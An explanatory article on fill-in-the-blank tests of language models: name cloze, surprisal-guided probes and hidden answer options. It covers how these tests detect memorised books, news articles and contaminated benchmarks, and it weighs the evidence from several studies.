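# Fill-in-the-blank tests of language models: what a model can restore when part of a text is hidden

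## What a fill-in-the-blank test of a language model measures

A fill-in-the-blank test of a language model removes part of a text, asks the model to restore it, and compares the answer with the original. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model stored a particular book or article during training, and whether questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) leaked into the training data. They also use them to check whether redacted text can be recovered from the rest of a document, or whether a text is in the collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. Correct answers are easy to count, but it is harder to tell where they came from, because a model can often work out a missing word in a text that was never in its training data.

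A sentence in Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart* describes a man and his family going to the farm with seed-yams, hoes and machetes at the start of the planting season, after heavy rain has softened the ground. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) removed the man's name and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the missing word. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo".

### The four steps

Every fill-in-the-blank test has four steps. The tester chooses what to hide, asks the model to restore it, compares the fill (whatever the model puts in the gap) with the original, and decides what the result means.

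What a test measures depends largely on the hidden span, the part of the text that the tester removes. Chang and colleagues hid one character's name in passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained no other names, a design they call a name cloze. If they had hidden the word "to" in "went to the farm", any competent model would have restored it, whether or not it knew Achebe's writing.

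The tester gives the model a prompt, which is the text it works from. The prompt in *Speak, Memory* stated that the passage was in the model's training data, that the answer was a single proper name, and that the model had to guess even if uncertain. The claim about training data was included with every passage, whether or not it was true. Two solved examples followed, one of which had the answer "Gerty", the name of a woman who enters a room "dressed and hatted" with a cup of tea.

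Comparing the model's answer with the hidden text is trivial for a single name but takes more care for a phrase or a paragraph. One correct name in one passage is weak evidence, so Chang and colleagues drew 100 passages from each book and calculated the share the model got right.

### How a model arrives at a fill

Most current language models produce text from left to right, using the words so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Random sampling picks each token with the probability the model gave it, so it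 would pick "the" about one time in three.

Greedy decoding is useful for testing because the same model with the same prompt always gives the same fill. But it discards the probabilities behind that fill, so a model that gives the right name a probability of 0.33 and a wrong name 0.44 fails the test just as a model that gives the right name a probability of zero does.

For a hidden span of several tokens the probabilities multiply. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write the probability of a sequence y₁, y₂, … yₙ after a prompt p as

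P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces a ten-token span without error about 35% of the time and a fifty-token span about 0.5% of the time. An exact match on a long span is therefore usually stronger evidence than one on a short span, unless the text is a template or repeats itself.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, developers take an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word that really comes next. This text, together with whatever the developers add in later stages, is the training data. The quantity that the first stage pushes down is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct next word, averaged over the text. The same quantity for a single word has a name of its own, surprisal:

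surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context).

A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), and a word with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of almost 10 bits. A model could easily restore the first word by luck, but random sampling would produce the second only about once in a thousand tries. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) base a test on this difference. They hide the high-surprisal words of a passage one at a time and count how many the model restores.

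A word's surprisal depends on which model computes it. If GPT-4 has stored Achebe's sentence, "Okonkwo" has a low surprisal for GPT-4 because training lowered it. The tester wants to know how easily a model that has *not* stored the sentence could guess the name. Ravichander and colleagues estimate this with probabilities from a second model, called a reference model. They used BERT, a small Google model from 2018, on the reasoning that small models memorise far less. They also used a second model because companies often do not share the probabilities that their own models compute. Much of the appeal of fill-in-the-blank tests is that they work without those probabilities, since the tester only needs to send a prompt and read the reply.

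### Members, memorised texts and contaminated benchmarks

A text is a member of a model's training data if the data included the text or a near-copy of it, and a non-member otherwise. Membership is a fact about the dataset, so anyone could determine it by searching the data if the developer published it.

A model has memorised a text if it holds information about that particular text, and so gives it a higher probability than the text's predictability explains. A model cannot memorise a text that was never in its training data, but it can train on a text and retain nothing that a tester could find. Ravichander and colleagues report that earlier work recovered only about 1% of training datasets by giving models part of a training text and asking for the rest. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the model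 may not have memorised the text, or it may have memorised it in a way that the chosen prompt does not bring out.

A benchmark is contaminated for a model when its questions or answers appear in the model's training data. For example, someone might post an exam question with its answer on a forum, and a developer might later train a model on a copy of that forum. The model may not have memorised the question, but if it has, it may answer from memory, and its score will then overstate the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

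A fill-in-the-blank test can only give evidence of memorisation. The tester infers membership or contamination from that evidence, since a memorised text must have been in the training data. A lack of evidence doesn't show that a text was absent, because many texts in the training data produce no detectable memorisation.

### Three routes to a correct fill

A model can restore a hidden span by recalling the text. In the sentence about Gerty and her cup of tea, nothing favours "Gerty" over "Mary" or "Susan", so it would be a good test of recall if the prompt did not already supply the answer. A model that restored her name without being given it, and did the same for other passages of the same book, would almost certainly have stored something from the book.

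A model can also fill a blank correctly by inference. Sometimes the context is enough. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a speaker who stands among roses, dahlias and peonies, "surrounded by" what are almost certainly flowers. Other blanks require general knowledge, such as the one after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". The model also learned the name Virginia Woolf from its training data, but it could have done so from any of thousands of texts, so a correct answer here is no reason to think that this particular sentence was among them.

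A model can fill in a blank by copying, without memory or inference, if the answer appears elsewhere in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the prompt supplies a text and tells the model to repeat it. They used OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose developers publish its training data, and tested 3,000 sequences from that data and 3,000 from outside it. The model reproduced both groups at the same rate. This is clearly not a serious test of memory, but a fill-in-the-blank test can accidentally allow copying too, if the hidden name appears again two sentences later or the system has fetched the full document and placed it in the prompt.

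Restoring "Okonkwo" is less clear evidence of memorization than restoring "Gerty". Yams, machetes and the first rains suggest a West African farm, and Okonkwo is probably the best-known farmer in West African fiction. A model could know that from study guides and reviews without having stored a line of the novel. Chang and colleagues did check how much the passages gave away the names. One of them took the same test using only the passages and got 0% right, while answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. Although it rests on one reader, this result is strong evidence against inference from the passage alone. It is weaker evidence against inference from the passage combined with a wide knowledge of literature, which the human reader set aside and the model could not.

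A model that reproduces a training text word for word is not always recalling it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the texts that models reproduce exactly into categories. One category is predictable boilerplate, where the model has the general pattern and fills in the gaps. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) looked for such differences inside the model. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and chose passages where the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 without error. They then trained small neural networks to sort these passages using only the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it.

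The sorting worked best with three classes. Passages count as "guessed" if about half or more of the continuation follows from the opening, for instance through repetition. Other reproduced passages count as "recalled", and the third class holds texts that the model does not reproduce. The worst-separated class scored 89 out of 100, compared with about 65 under the older four-way scheme. The three-way division still scored higher than every four-way scheme after a correction for three classes being easier to tell apart than four. The model relied on connections in its early layers for guessed passages, and on short-range connections in its last layers for recalled ones. The evidence is indirect and covers a single model family, but it suggests that inference and recall are different processes in the model, and that a count of exactly reproduced training texts mixes the two.

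### Scoring the fills and judging the test

Exact match, the strictest way to compare a fill with the original, counts a fill as correct only if the two are identical after trivial clean-up. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2016) ignored punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" when scoring answers in *SQuAD*, a collection of reading questions. Even so, people who answered the questions matched one another's answers only 77% of the time. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match therefore suits one-word names better than phrases, where it rejects answers that a reasonable person would accept.

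For longer spans many researchers use ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, devised for grading summaries. It rests on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take Lin's own example. The original is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "police kill the gunman". The longest shared sequence is "police … the gunman", three words. Three of the four words in the original are in it, and so are three of the four words in the candidate. ROUGE-L combines the two fractions as

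F = 2 × (3/4 × 3/4) / (3/4 + 3/4) = 0.75.

The candidate "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, since only two words now match in order. Such partial credit is a drawback in a test of memory, because "police arrested the gunman" also scores 0.75 even though it misses the word a tester would most want to see.

The tester needs a rule for turning the scores of individual fills into a verdict on a text. In their test on novels, Ravichander and colleagues count a passage as memorised when the model restores at least two of its surprising words, so that a single lucky match is not enough. To evaluate a rule, the tester tries it on texts already known to be members or non-members. Suppose the rule flags 60 of 100 members and 10 of 100 non-members. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are members, is 60 out of 70, or 86%. Its recall, the share of members that it flags, is 60%. (This "recall"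 is a property of the test, not the model's recall of a text.) Its false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, is 10%.

Precision is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of texts. If the same 100 members are mixed with 1,000 non-members, the rule flags 60 members and about 100 non-members, and its precision drops to 37.5%, although the rule is as good as before. Recall can also mislead, because members that the model never memorised count as misses. The false-positive rate is meaningful only if the non-members resemble the texts being tested, which matched controls are meant to ensure.

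### From readers to models

Fill-in-the-blank tests are much older than language models. Wilson L. Taylor introduced the "cloze procedure" in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. Taylor deleted words at random and reasoned that the more of them readers could restore, the more readable the text was. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a gap. Matuschak stresses in notes on Taylor's paper that Taylor distinguished the procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, where the examiner chooses which words to delete in order to test what a person knows. By that standard, the tests of memorisation are closer to the exam than to the original cloze procedure, because their designers choose the hidden span for what it can reveal about the model.

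Researchers first used blanks in language modelling to train models. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, credited Taylor's task as their inspiration. They picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They used the score on these predictions only to adjust the model. In 2023, Chang and colleagues returned to using blanks as a test, hiding names to find out what a model's training data contained. Two years later, Ravichander and colleagues removed the need for names, so that news articles and benchmark questions could be tested in the same way as novels.

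## Hiding names and other words that context does not give away

When Chang and colleagues began their work on novels, literary scholars had started to use ChatGPT and GPT-4 to analyse fiction. OpenAI did not publish its training data, so a scholar who got a good answer about a passage could not tell whether the model had worked it out from the passage or already knew the book. The team needed a test that used only the model's replies and had answers that were hard to get without knowing the book.

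### The name cloze

The team assembled 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020. Of these, 91 date from before 1923 and are in the public domain in the United States. The rest are Pulitzer Prize nominees, bestsellers, novels by Black authors, English-language fiction from outside the US and UK, and genre fiction such as horror and romance. The team took the pre-1923 texts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and bought and scanned printed copies of the others.

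They then used BookNLP, a program that labels the people, places and other named things in a novel, to find usable passages. Each passage had to consist of complete sentences, be 40 to 60 tokens long, and contain exactly one personal name and no other named entity. The last condition makes the test hard, because if "Darcy" were left in the passage, a model with any knowledge of *Pride and Prejudice* could guess "Elizabeth". The team left out books with fewer than 100 such passages and replaced each name with a mask symbol.

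The prompt ruled out pronouns, since "he" or "she" would fit most of the gaps, and required a guess even when the model was uncertain. Otherwise a model could decline to answer, and its score would depend on how often it declined as well as on which names it could restore. The two solved examples, with the answers "Ponyboy" and "Gerty", showed the model how to mark its answer so that a program could score it. The whole experiment, with 57,100 passages for each of two models, cost about $400.

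### Which books the models knew

GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those in the first Harry Potter book. It got 62% in *Pride and Prejudice*, 57% in *1984* and 30% in *Things Fall Apart*. ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, got 82% in *Alice* and 43% in Harry Potter.

GPT-4 scored far lower on most books. It averaged 24% on the novels from before 1923 and almost the same on science fiction and fantasy, but only 5% on horror. It averaged between 1.7% and 3.3% on every other group, with the lowest average on novels by Black authors.

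Chang and colleagues also gave the passages to BERT, as an example of a language model that simply predicts words. It scored close to zero on nearly every book, but restored 13% of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's developers had trained it partly on BookCorpus, which its creators described as a collection of free books by unpublished authors. In a public copy of BookCorpus, the team found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which E. L. James had first put online as fan fiction. They also found Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*, on which BERT had scored 7% and 5%. This is the best evidence in the study that the test works, because the researchers could check BERT's training data and the books were in it.

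They could not do that for GPT-4, so they looked at how often each book appears on the web. They took ten strings of ten words from each book and counted exact matches in Google, in Bing and in two large public text collections, C4 and the Pile. They compared these counts with GPT-4's scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For books published before 1928, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on where they searched. For later books, it was between 0.21 and 0.41. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for a string from the first Harry Potter book and 41 for one from *A Game of Thrones*.

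The correlation fits the idea that models memorise what they see often, but Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity raises both numbers. A popular book has more copies online, and more reviews, quotation pages and study guides. Many of the matches for copyrighted books came from sites such as Goodreads and LitCharts, which contain excerpts. A high score therefore doesn't show that a developer trained the model on the complete book.

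The name cloze scores helped predict how the models performed on other tasks. The team gave each model a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years. A scholar who tested this dating method on famous novels would badly overestimate its accuracy on forgotten ones.

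A model can date a passage by recognising the book and recalling a fact about it, so the team also tried a task where this would not work. They asked GPT-4 how much time passes within a passage and compared its estimates with those of human annotators who did not know which book they were reading. The correlation was 0.50 for the top tenth of books and 0.27 for the bottom tenth, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were almost the same (0.47 and 0.46). So there is good evidence that knowing a book helps a model with facts about it, but very little evidence that it helps the model read the passage.

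### Choosing words by surprisal

The name cloze is limited to texts with characters. A news report usually names several people and places in one paragraph, and a science exam question may name nobody. Ravichander and colleagues kept the format but used BERT as the reference model to find other words that are hard to guess. They call these tests information-guided probes.

They measured how surprising a word *w* is in two ways. One is its surprisal, given the context *c* on both sides of the gap. The other is its rank, the number of words in the vocabulary V that the reference model considers more likely:

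Rank(w) = |{x ∈ V : P(x | c) > P(w | c)}|.

Surprisal and rank can give different results. Suppose BERT gives one word a probability of 0.99999 and the word that is really in the text 0.000005. The real word's surprisal is very high, but only one word in the vocabulary is more likely. If something ruled out that top word, the model might well predict the real word next, so the real word would be a poor test of memory, and the rank measure excludes it.

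Ravichander and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data. A word qualified if its log probability was below −12 (about six in a million with natural logarithms) or if more than 2,000 words were more likely. They hid at most ten words per passage, one at a time. The method picked out "loam" in a sentence about a woman resting her head on the ground, and "hexagon" in a remark that someone is so far from the speaker's inner circle that they are "basically a hexagon". For fiction they also tried a third option, hiding characters' names as before. The prompt was close to the 2023 one and kept the names Ponyboy and Gerty, but it asked for a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

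BERT's drawback as a reference model is its limited knowledge of the world. It may assign a very low probability to a politician's name in a news story where any newer model would easily predict it. The team therefore added a knowledge filter. They gave the same blanks to small instruction-following models, Mistral and Alpaca, and dropped every word that these models could supply. One version of the filter was quite strict because they asked for 100 words that might fit the blank.

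### Results on novels, news and benchmarks

The largest test used 8,000 excerpts from BookMIA. About half the texts in this collection come from popular older books, and the rest come from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. Ravichander and colleagues applied their rule of at least two restored words and compared the results with prefix completion. In prefix completion, the model continues a text from its first 50 words, and the tester measures the longest sequence of words that the continuation shares with the original.

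Each cell below gives precision, recall and false-positive rate as percentages. The team reported precision and recall, and the false-positive rate follows from those two figures and the share of members.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix completion | 53 / 70 / 61 | 57 / 64 / 48 | 53 / 35 / 30 |
| Hidden names | 83 / 47 / 10 | 82 / 75 / 16 | 76 / 30 / 9 |
| Hidden words of low probability | 76 / 12 / 4 | 82 / 62 / 14 | 65 / 9 / 5 |
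| Hidden words with many likelier alternatives | 74 / 11 / 4 | 83 / 64 / 13 | 64 / 7 / 4 |

Prefix completion was barely more precise here than flagging every excerpt, which would have a precision of 50%. Hiding words was much more precise with all three models. With GPT-4, hiding the words that BERT selected worked almost as well as hiding names, which is necessary if the method is to work on texts without characters. With the two weaker models, the method missed about nine members in ten. Model size seems to matter a lot, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 restored roughly seven times as many surprising words as the 7-billion-parameter version.

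The comparison is somewhat unfair to prefix completion, because the prompt for novels told the model to "complete the following text with more than 150 words", which a model could easily treat as a request to make something up. The team also acknowledges that the two halves of BookMIA differ in more than membership, since one contains famous books and the other new ones. When a tester can get the model's own probabilities, they are better evidence than hidden words. Ravichander and colleagues recommend methods that use them, which reached a precision of 96% to 99% on Llama-2-70B while finding about a tenth of the members.

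The results on news were weaker. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted 100 articles that it said GPT-4 had memorised. Ravichander and colleagues compared results on these articles with results on 100 CNN articles from 2023, published after the models' training data ended. By May 2024 the models no longer reproduced the Times articles word for word, possibly because OpenAI had added further training or an output filter.

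When the team hid words for which many alternatives were more likely, the test on GPT-4 flagged 44 of the Times articles. Its precision was 65%, so it also flagged 24 of the CNN articles. With the knowledge filter, it flagged 14 Times articles and 6 CNN articles. That ratio is better, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Prefix completion on GPT-4 flagged more CNN articles than Times articles.

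The order reversed on GPT-3.5, where prefix completion flagged 61 Times articles and 41 from CNN, while the filtered probes flagged 3 and 5. The filtered probes alone would give no reason to think that GPT-3.5 had seen the Times articles. CNN is also an imperfect control for the Times, because its articles differ in house style and subject as well as in date. Even the gap between 44 and 24 could partly reflect how easy each outlet's words are to guess.

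For benchmarks, the team first contaminated a model on purpose by training GPT-3.5 further on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions released after GPT-3.5's original training data ended. The share of low-probability words the model restored rose from 17% to 90%, or from 7% to 85% with the knowledge filter. In an earlier test, in which ChatGPT chose the words to hide, the share rose from 39% to 89%. All three tests detected the contamination, but choosing low-probability words greatly reduced how many blanks the uncontaminated model could fill.

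This was an easy case, since the model had just been trained on these questions. A model would remember much less of a benchmark question that appeared only once or twice among trillions of tokens. The team also tested two older benchmarks. They found almost no sign of contamination on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4 restored 14% of the words that passed the filter, which they call slight evidence of contamination.

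The evidence that GPT-4 had seen the questions before is very slight. Only 51 words passed the filter, and GPT-4 restored seven of them (14%). One was "photosynthesis", in a question that asks which of several things is produced during it. Another was hydrochloric acid, in a question about what happens when you add it to zinc. That is a standard school experiment, so a model that knows some chemistry could fill the gap without having seen the question.

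### What the 2023 baselines rule out

The same doubt applies to the name cloze. Of its three baselines, a human reader scored 0%, the constant answer "Mary" scored 0.6% and BERT scored close to zero. GPT-4 therefore could not have reached its high scores by inferring the names from the passages alone or by naming common characters at random.

A tester also needs to know how often GPT-4 itself would restore the names in comparable novels it had never seen, and none of the baselines measures that. BERT is far worse than GPT-4 at using hints. BERT also received only the passage, without the instructions, so it could answer with words that weren't names.

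Unlike the human reader, GPT-4 could draw on what it had learned about literature. One of the passages from *Pride and Prejudice* describes a worried woman who cannot have the carriage, and "as she was no horsewoman, walking was her only alternative". Someone who had never opened the novel could fill that gap by remembering Elizabeth Bennet's muddy walk from a film. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the test on open models and noticed words such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles" in the Harry Potter passages. BookNLP does not label these words as names, but they identify the book. A model that recognises the book can answer with its main character and will often be right. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* the hidden name is presumably "Alice" most of the time, so GPT-4's score of 98% there may show little more than that it recognises the book.

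The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues listed names typical of the highest-scoring books and an equal number typical of the lowest-scoring ones, then looked at the models' wrong answers for other books. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were clearly more likely to give a name from a high-scoring book. A model that tends to guess names from famous books will be right more often when the book is famous, and a baseline that always answers "Mary" does not account for this.

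GPT-4's scores on English-language fiction from outside the US and UK are a good reply to part of this. The model restored only about 2% of the names, even though some of the books were probably in its training data, so its chance of guessing a name in a novel it doesn't know must be very low. These scores are a better baseline than any of the three the team set up, because they come from the model under test. They are still imperfect, because obscure novels lack the telltale words and well-known characters that make a famous novel easy to recognise.

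Later studies suggest that the guessing rate depends heavily on how strictly the tester follows the original rules. Hiding names in BookMIA excerpts from 2023 led to a false alarm on GPT-4 about 16% of the time, even though the model had to restore two words. One likely reason is that other names stay visible. In one of the examples from older books that Ravichander and colleagues published, "Wemmick" is hidden in a passage that mentions both Pip and Mr. Jaggers.

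In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) ran the test on six models, using 12,916 books. Five of the models averaged between 11% and 16%. GPT-3.5 averaged 12%, compared with 2.5% on the 571 novels tested in 2023, even though most of the new books were far less famous. Its score was probably higher because Jia and Nagaraj also hid places and organisations, and because most of their books were nonfiction. A model could guess "London" in a history of Parliament without having seen the book.

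About half of their books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers are known or suspected to have used. To estimate the effect of being in Books3, Jia and Nagaraj compared books from years that it covers well with books from years that it covers poorly. Being in Books3 raised the score by one to three percentage points for five of the models and made no measurable difference for the smallest. They describe the effect on OpenAI's models as an increase of 21% to 23%, which is two or three percentage points as a share of a low average. Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this gain is an artefact of the method and of a narrow definition of performance. Even if the gain is real, most of the correct answers did not depend on Books3. They could still reflect memory, since text from the other books may have entered the training data from another source.

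A cleaner comparison needs texts that the model cannot have seen. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) compared about 100 scientific preprints from late 2020, which they assumed were in the training data, with about 100 that appeared after the models' training data ended. They hid one name in a passage of about 500 characters, which could also contain other names. GPT-4o restored 61% of the names in the older papers and 50% in the newer ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 64% and 60%. The models could therefore fill half or more of the blanks without having seen the text.

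When Janicki and colleagues hid every name in the passage, GPT-4o's scores fell to 40% on older papers and 32% on newer ones, and Claude's fell to 46% and 36%. All six models did better on the older papers. Janicki and colleagues conclude that the name cloze cannot reliably detect membership. Their conclusion holds for the test they ran, which judged a paper by a single blank in a passage that often contained other names. It doesn't rule out a test with 100 strict passages per book, which would show a steady difference in rates.

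The very high scores of 2023 still show that GPT-4 knew those books well, though perhaps not word for word, since no guessing rate in these studies comes close to 98% or 76%. The scores in the middle are much harder to interpret. GPT-4 restored 9% of the names in Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and 7% in Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*. Both scores are well above its average of about 2% on novels by Black authors, but both books are classics with a large secondary literature. The right comparison would be with equally well-known novels that GPT-4 had not read, and few of those exist. To interpret scores of this size, testers have to measure the model's success on suitable non-members, as Cooper and colleagues do in their calibrated test.

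### Screening stories and auditing models

Researchers now also use the name cloze to find texts that models do *not* know. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stop a story partway through, let language models play the characters from there, and compare the result with the author's own continuation. A model that remembered the story could simply follow the original plot, so they chose 20 short stories from magazines published in 2026 and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas, and screened each on six current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

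The screening gave the models five tasks. They had to identify a story from its first 300 words, restore a character's name in a 50-word passage, continue a 60-word opening word for word, predict the ending from a synopsis, and say what they knew of the story from its title, author and venue. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked every warning by hand and found none caused by a model having memorized a story. They traced the warnings to names that are easy to guess, scene headers that recur throughout the scripts, and technical faults that disappeared on a second run. They replaced one story because any of the models could guess its hidden names.

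Hardly any model could have trained on these texts, least of all on the unpublished scripts, so the screening also serves as a small control experiment. It shows that current models restore names in stories they have not seen, often enough to raise false alarms. A false alarm does little harm here, because the researchers can look at the passage or pick another story. A missed case would be more serious, and a failed name cloze is weak evidence that a text is new to a model. Much of the evidence that these texts are new comes from their recent dates and the other four checks.

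The tool garak, which security testers use to look for weaknesses in language models, includes this test in its module for leaks of training data. The module's documentation cites Chang and colleagues. The test hides names in passages from literature, Harry Potter, the New York Times and the Guardian, using a small selection from each by default. It accepts an answer if the expected word appears anywhere in the reply, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Companion tests give the model the beginning of each text and check whether it continues as the original does.

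The module has no unseen novels or articles for comparison. A high score on Harry Potter is hardly surprising for any large model, and a moderate score on news articles could come from having memorised them or from knowing who was in the news. If a new model restores more names in Guardian articles than its predecessor, it may have memorised more articles or just be better at guessing.

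## Hiding a word or an answer option in a test question

Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice, so a tester can also hide one of the wrong answers that the question's writer made up. MMLU, a widely used benchmark that covers 57 subjects from philosophy to college physics, gives four options for each question. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the multiple-choice format to look for contamination, with a method they called Testset Slot Guessing, or TS-Guessing.

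### The two forms of TS-Guessing

In the first form, the tester hides an important word in the question. For example, Deng and colleagues hide "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?" "Sweet" or "yellow" would also fit the gap, so they reason that a model that answers "fortune" may have seen the question before. They had ChatGPT pick the most informative word in each question, then used a grammar tool to check that it was a noun, a verb or an adjective.

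The example also shows the weakness of this form. The origin of fortune cookies is a popular piece of trivia, and hardly anyone asks where yellow cookies originated, so a model could answer "fortune" because it has learned which questions about cookies are common.

In the second form, the tester hides one of the wrong options. The tester shows the model the question and the other options, tells it which option is correct, and asks it to write the missing option. Hiding the correct option would be a poor test of memory, because a model that knows the subject could restore it.

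An invented test question might ask "Which organ in the human body produces insulin?" and offer the options "pancreas", "liver", "spleen" and "thyroid". A model that knows some biology will answer "pancreas", but it cannot work out from biology that the writer chose "spleen" rather than "stomach" as a wrong option. Knowledge of a subject narrows down the wrong options but does not determine their wording, so it is better to hide a wrong option than the correct answer.

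Some wrong options are still easy to restore. MMLU has questions about two statements, with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Anyone who sees three of these can supply the fourth. Deng and colleagues therefore removed questions whose options were only "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", mathematical symbols, or similarly simple expressions. They also removed questions in which any two options had a ROUGE-L score above 0.65, since a model could then restore the hidden option by changing a word or two in a visible one.

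These rules catch options that share words, but they can miss options that belong to a small, familiar group. "Liver" and "spleen" have a ROUGE-L score of zero, yet a model shown three organs will name a fourth, and there are few enough organs that it could guess the hidden one.

### The results of 2023

On MMLU, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden wrong options exactly and GPT-4 restored 57%. Neither model got more than 12% on any of the five other benchmarks that Deng and colleagues tested this way. They concluded that MMLU could be heavily contaminated. They also noted that GPT-4, a much stronger model, did little better than ChatGPT, which suggests that the task does not depend much on reasoning.

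The low scores on the other benchmarks are some evidence that the two models could not simply guess the hidden wrong options, but some benchmarks have options that are harder to guess than others. HellaSwag, where GPT-4 restored 2%, asks for the best continuation of a scene, and its wrong options are machine-written sentence endings. Matching one of those exactly is much harder than matching a two-word answer from a school exam.

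One of the successes that Deng and colleagues single out is also less surprising than it looks. ChatGPT restored the hidden option "Drug traffickers" in a question that asks which option is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China. Because of the "not", every wrong option has to be a nonstate actor that does threaten the country, and most people would name drug traffickers among the first.

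To check that the method detects contamination, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the MMLU test questions. It then restored almost 100% of the hidden words and hidden options. This shows that TS-Guessing works on a model that has just studied the questions, but not how a model that had never seen them would score. The original ChatGPT can't provide that comparison because it may have already seen them.

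Deng and colleagues tested the first form on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. ChatGPT restored 16% of the hidden words, GPT-4 17% and Anthropic's Claude 2 23%. When the prompt included the web address of the question's source, the scores rose to 25%, 29% and 37%. The researchers treat the address as a hint that might help a model remember the question, but a model could have copied some of the words from it, because the address of an encyclopaedia article usually contains its title.

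TS-Guessing can also miss contamination. Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer to the question, however the prompt was worded. Llama 2 13B may therefore have scored 0% on MMLU because it didn't follow the instructions. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncovering the Tells* that rigid multiple-choice prompts distort what a model would naturally write.

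Comparing models on the same questions helps a little, because the options are then equally conventional for all of them. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports average ROUGE-L scores for hidden options and treats anything above 0.4 as a sign of contamination. On ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.67 and Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about the same size, scored 0.08. Qwen is unlikely to be that much better at guessing, so it had probably seen at least some of the questions, unless Llama misunderstood the task. On MMLU, Qwen scored 0.41, barely over the threshold.

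### The 2026 audit of MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied both forms to six newer models. They drew nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all. For the first form, they hid the longest word in each question, excluding common function words and words with fewer than five letters. For the second, they hid a wrong option and told the model which option was correct.

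A question counted as contaminated for a model if the model restored the hidden word exactly, or if its version of the hidden option matched at least half of the words. On average, 72.5% of the questions counted as contaminated.

| Model | Flagged | Question word, exact | Wrong option, at least half | Wrong option, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
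| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |
| Average | 72.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 14.2% |

Reddy and Karmakar also searched the web for the same questions, using the search service Tavily. They counted a question as contaminated if the top results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. Only 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. They conclude that the models have memorised most of the benchmark and that a web search misses most of this.

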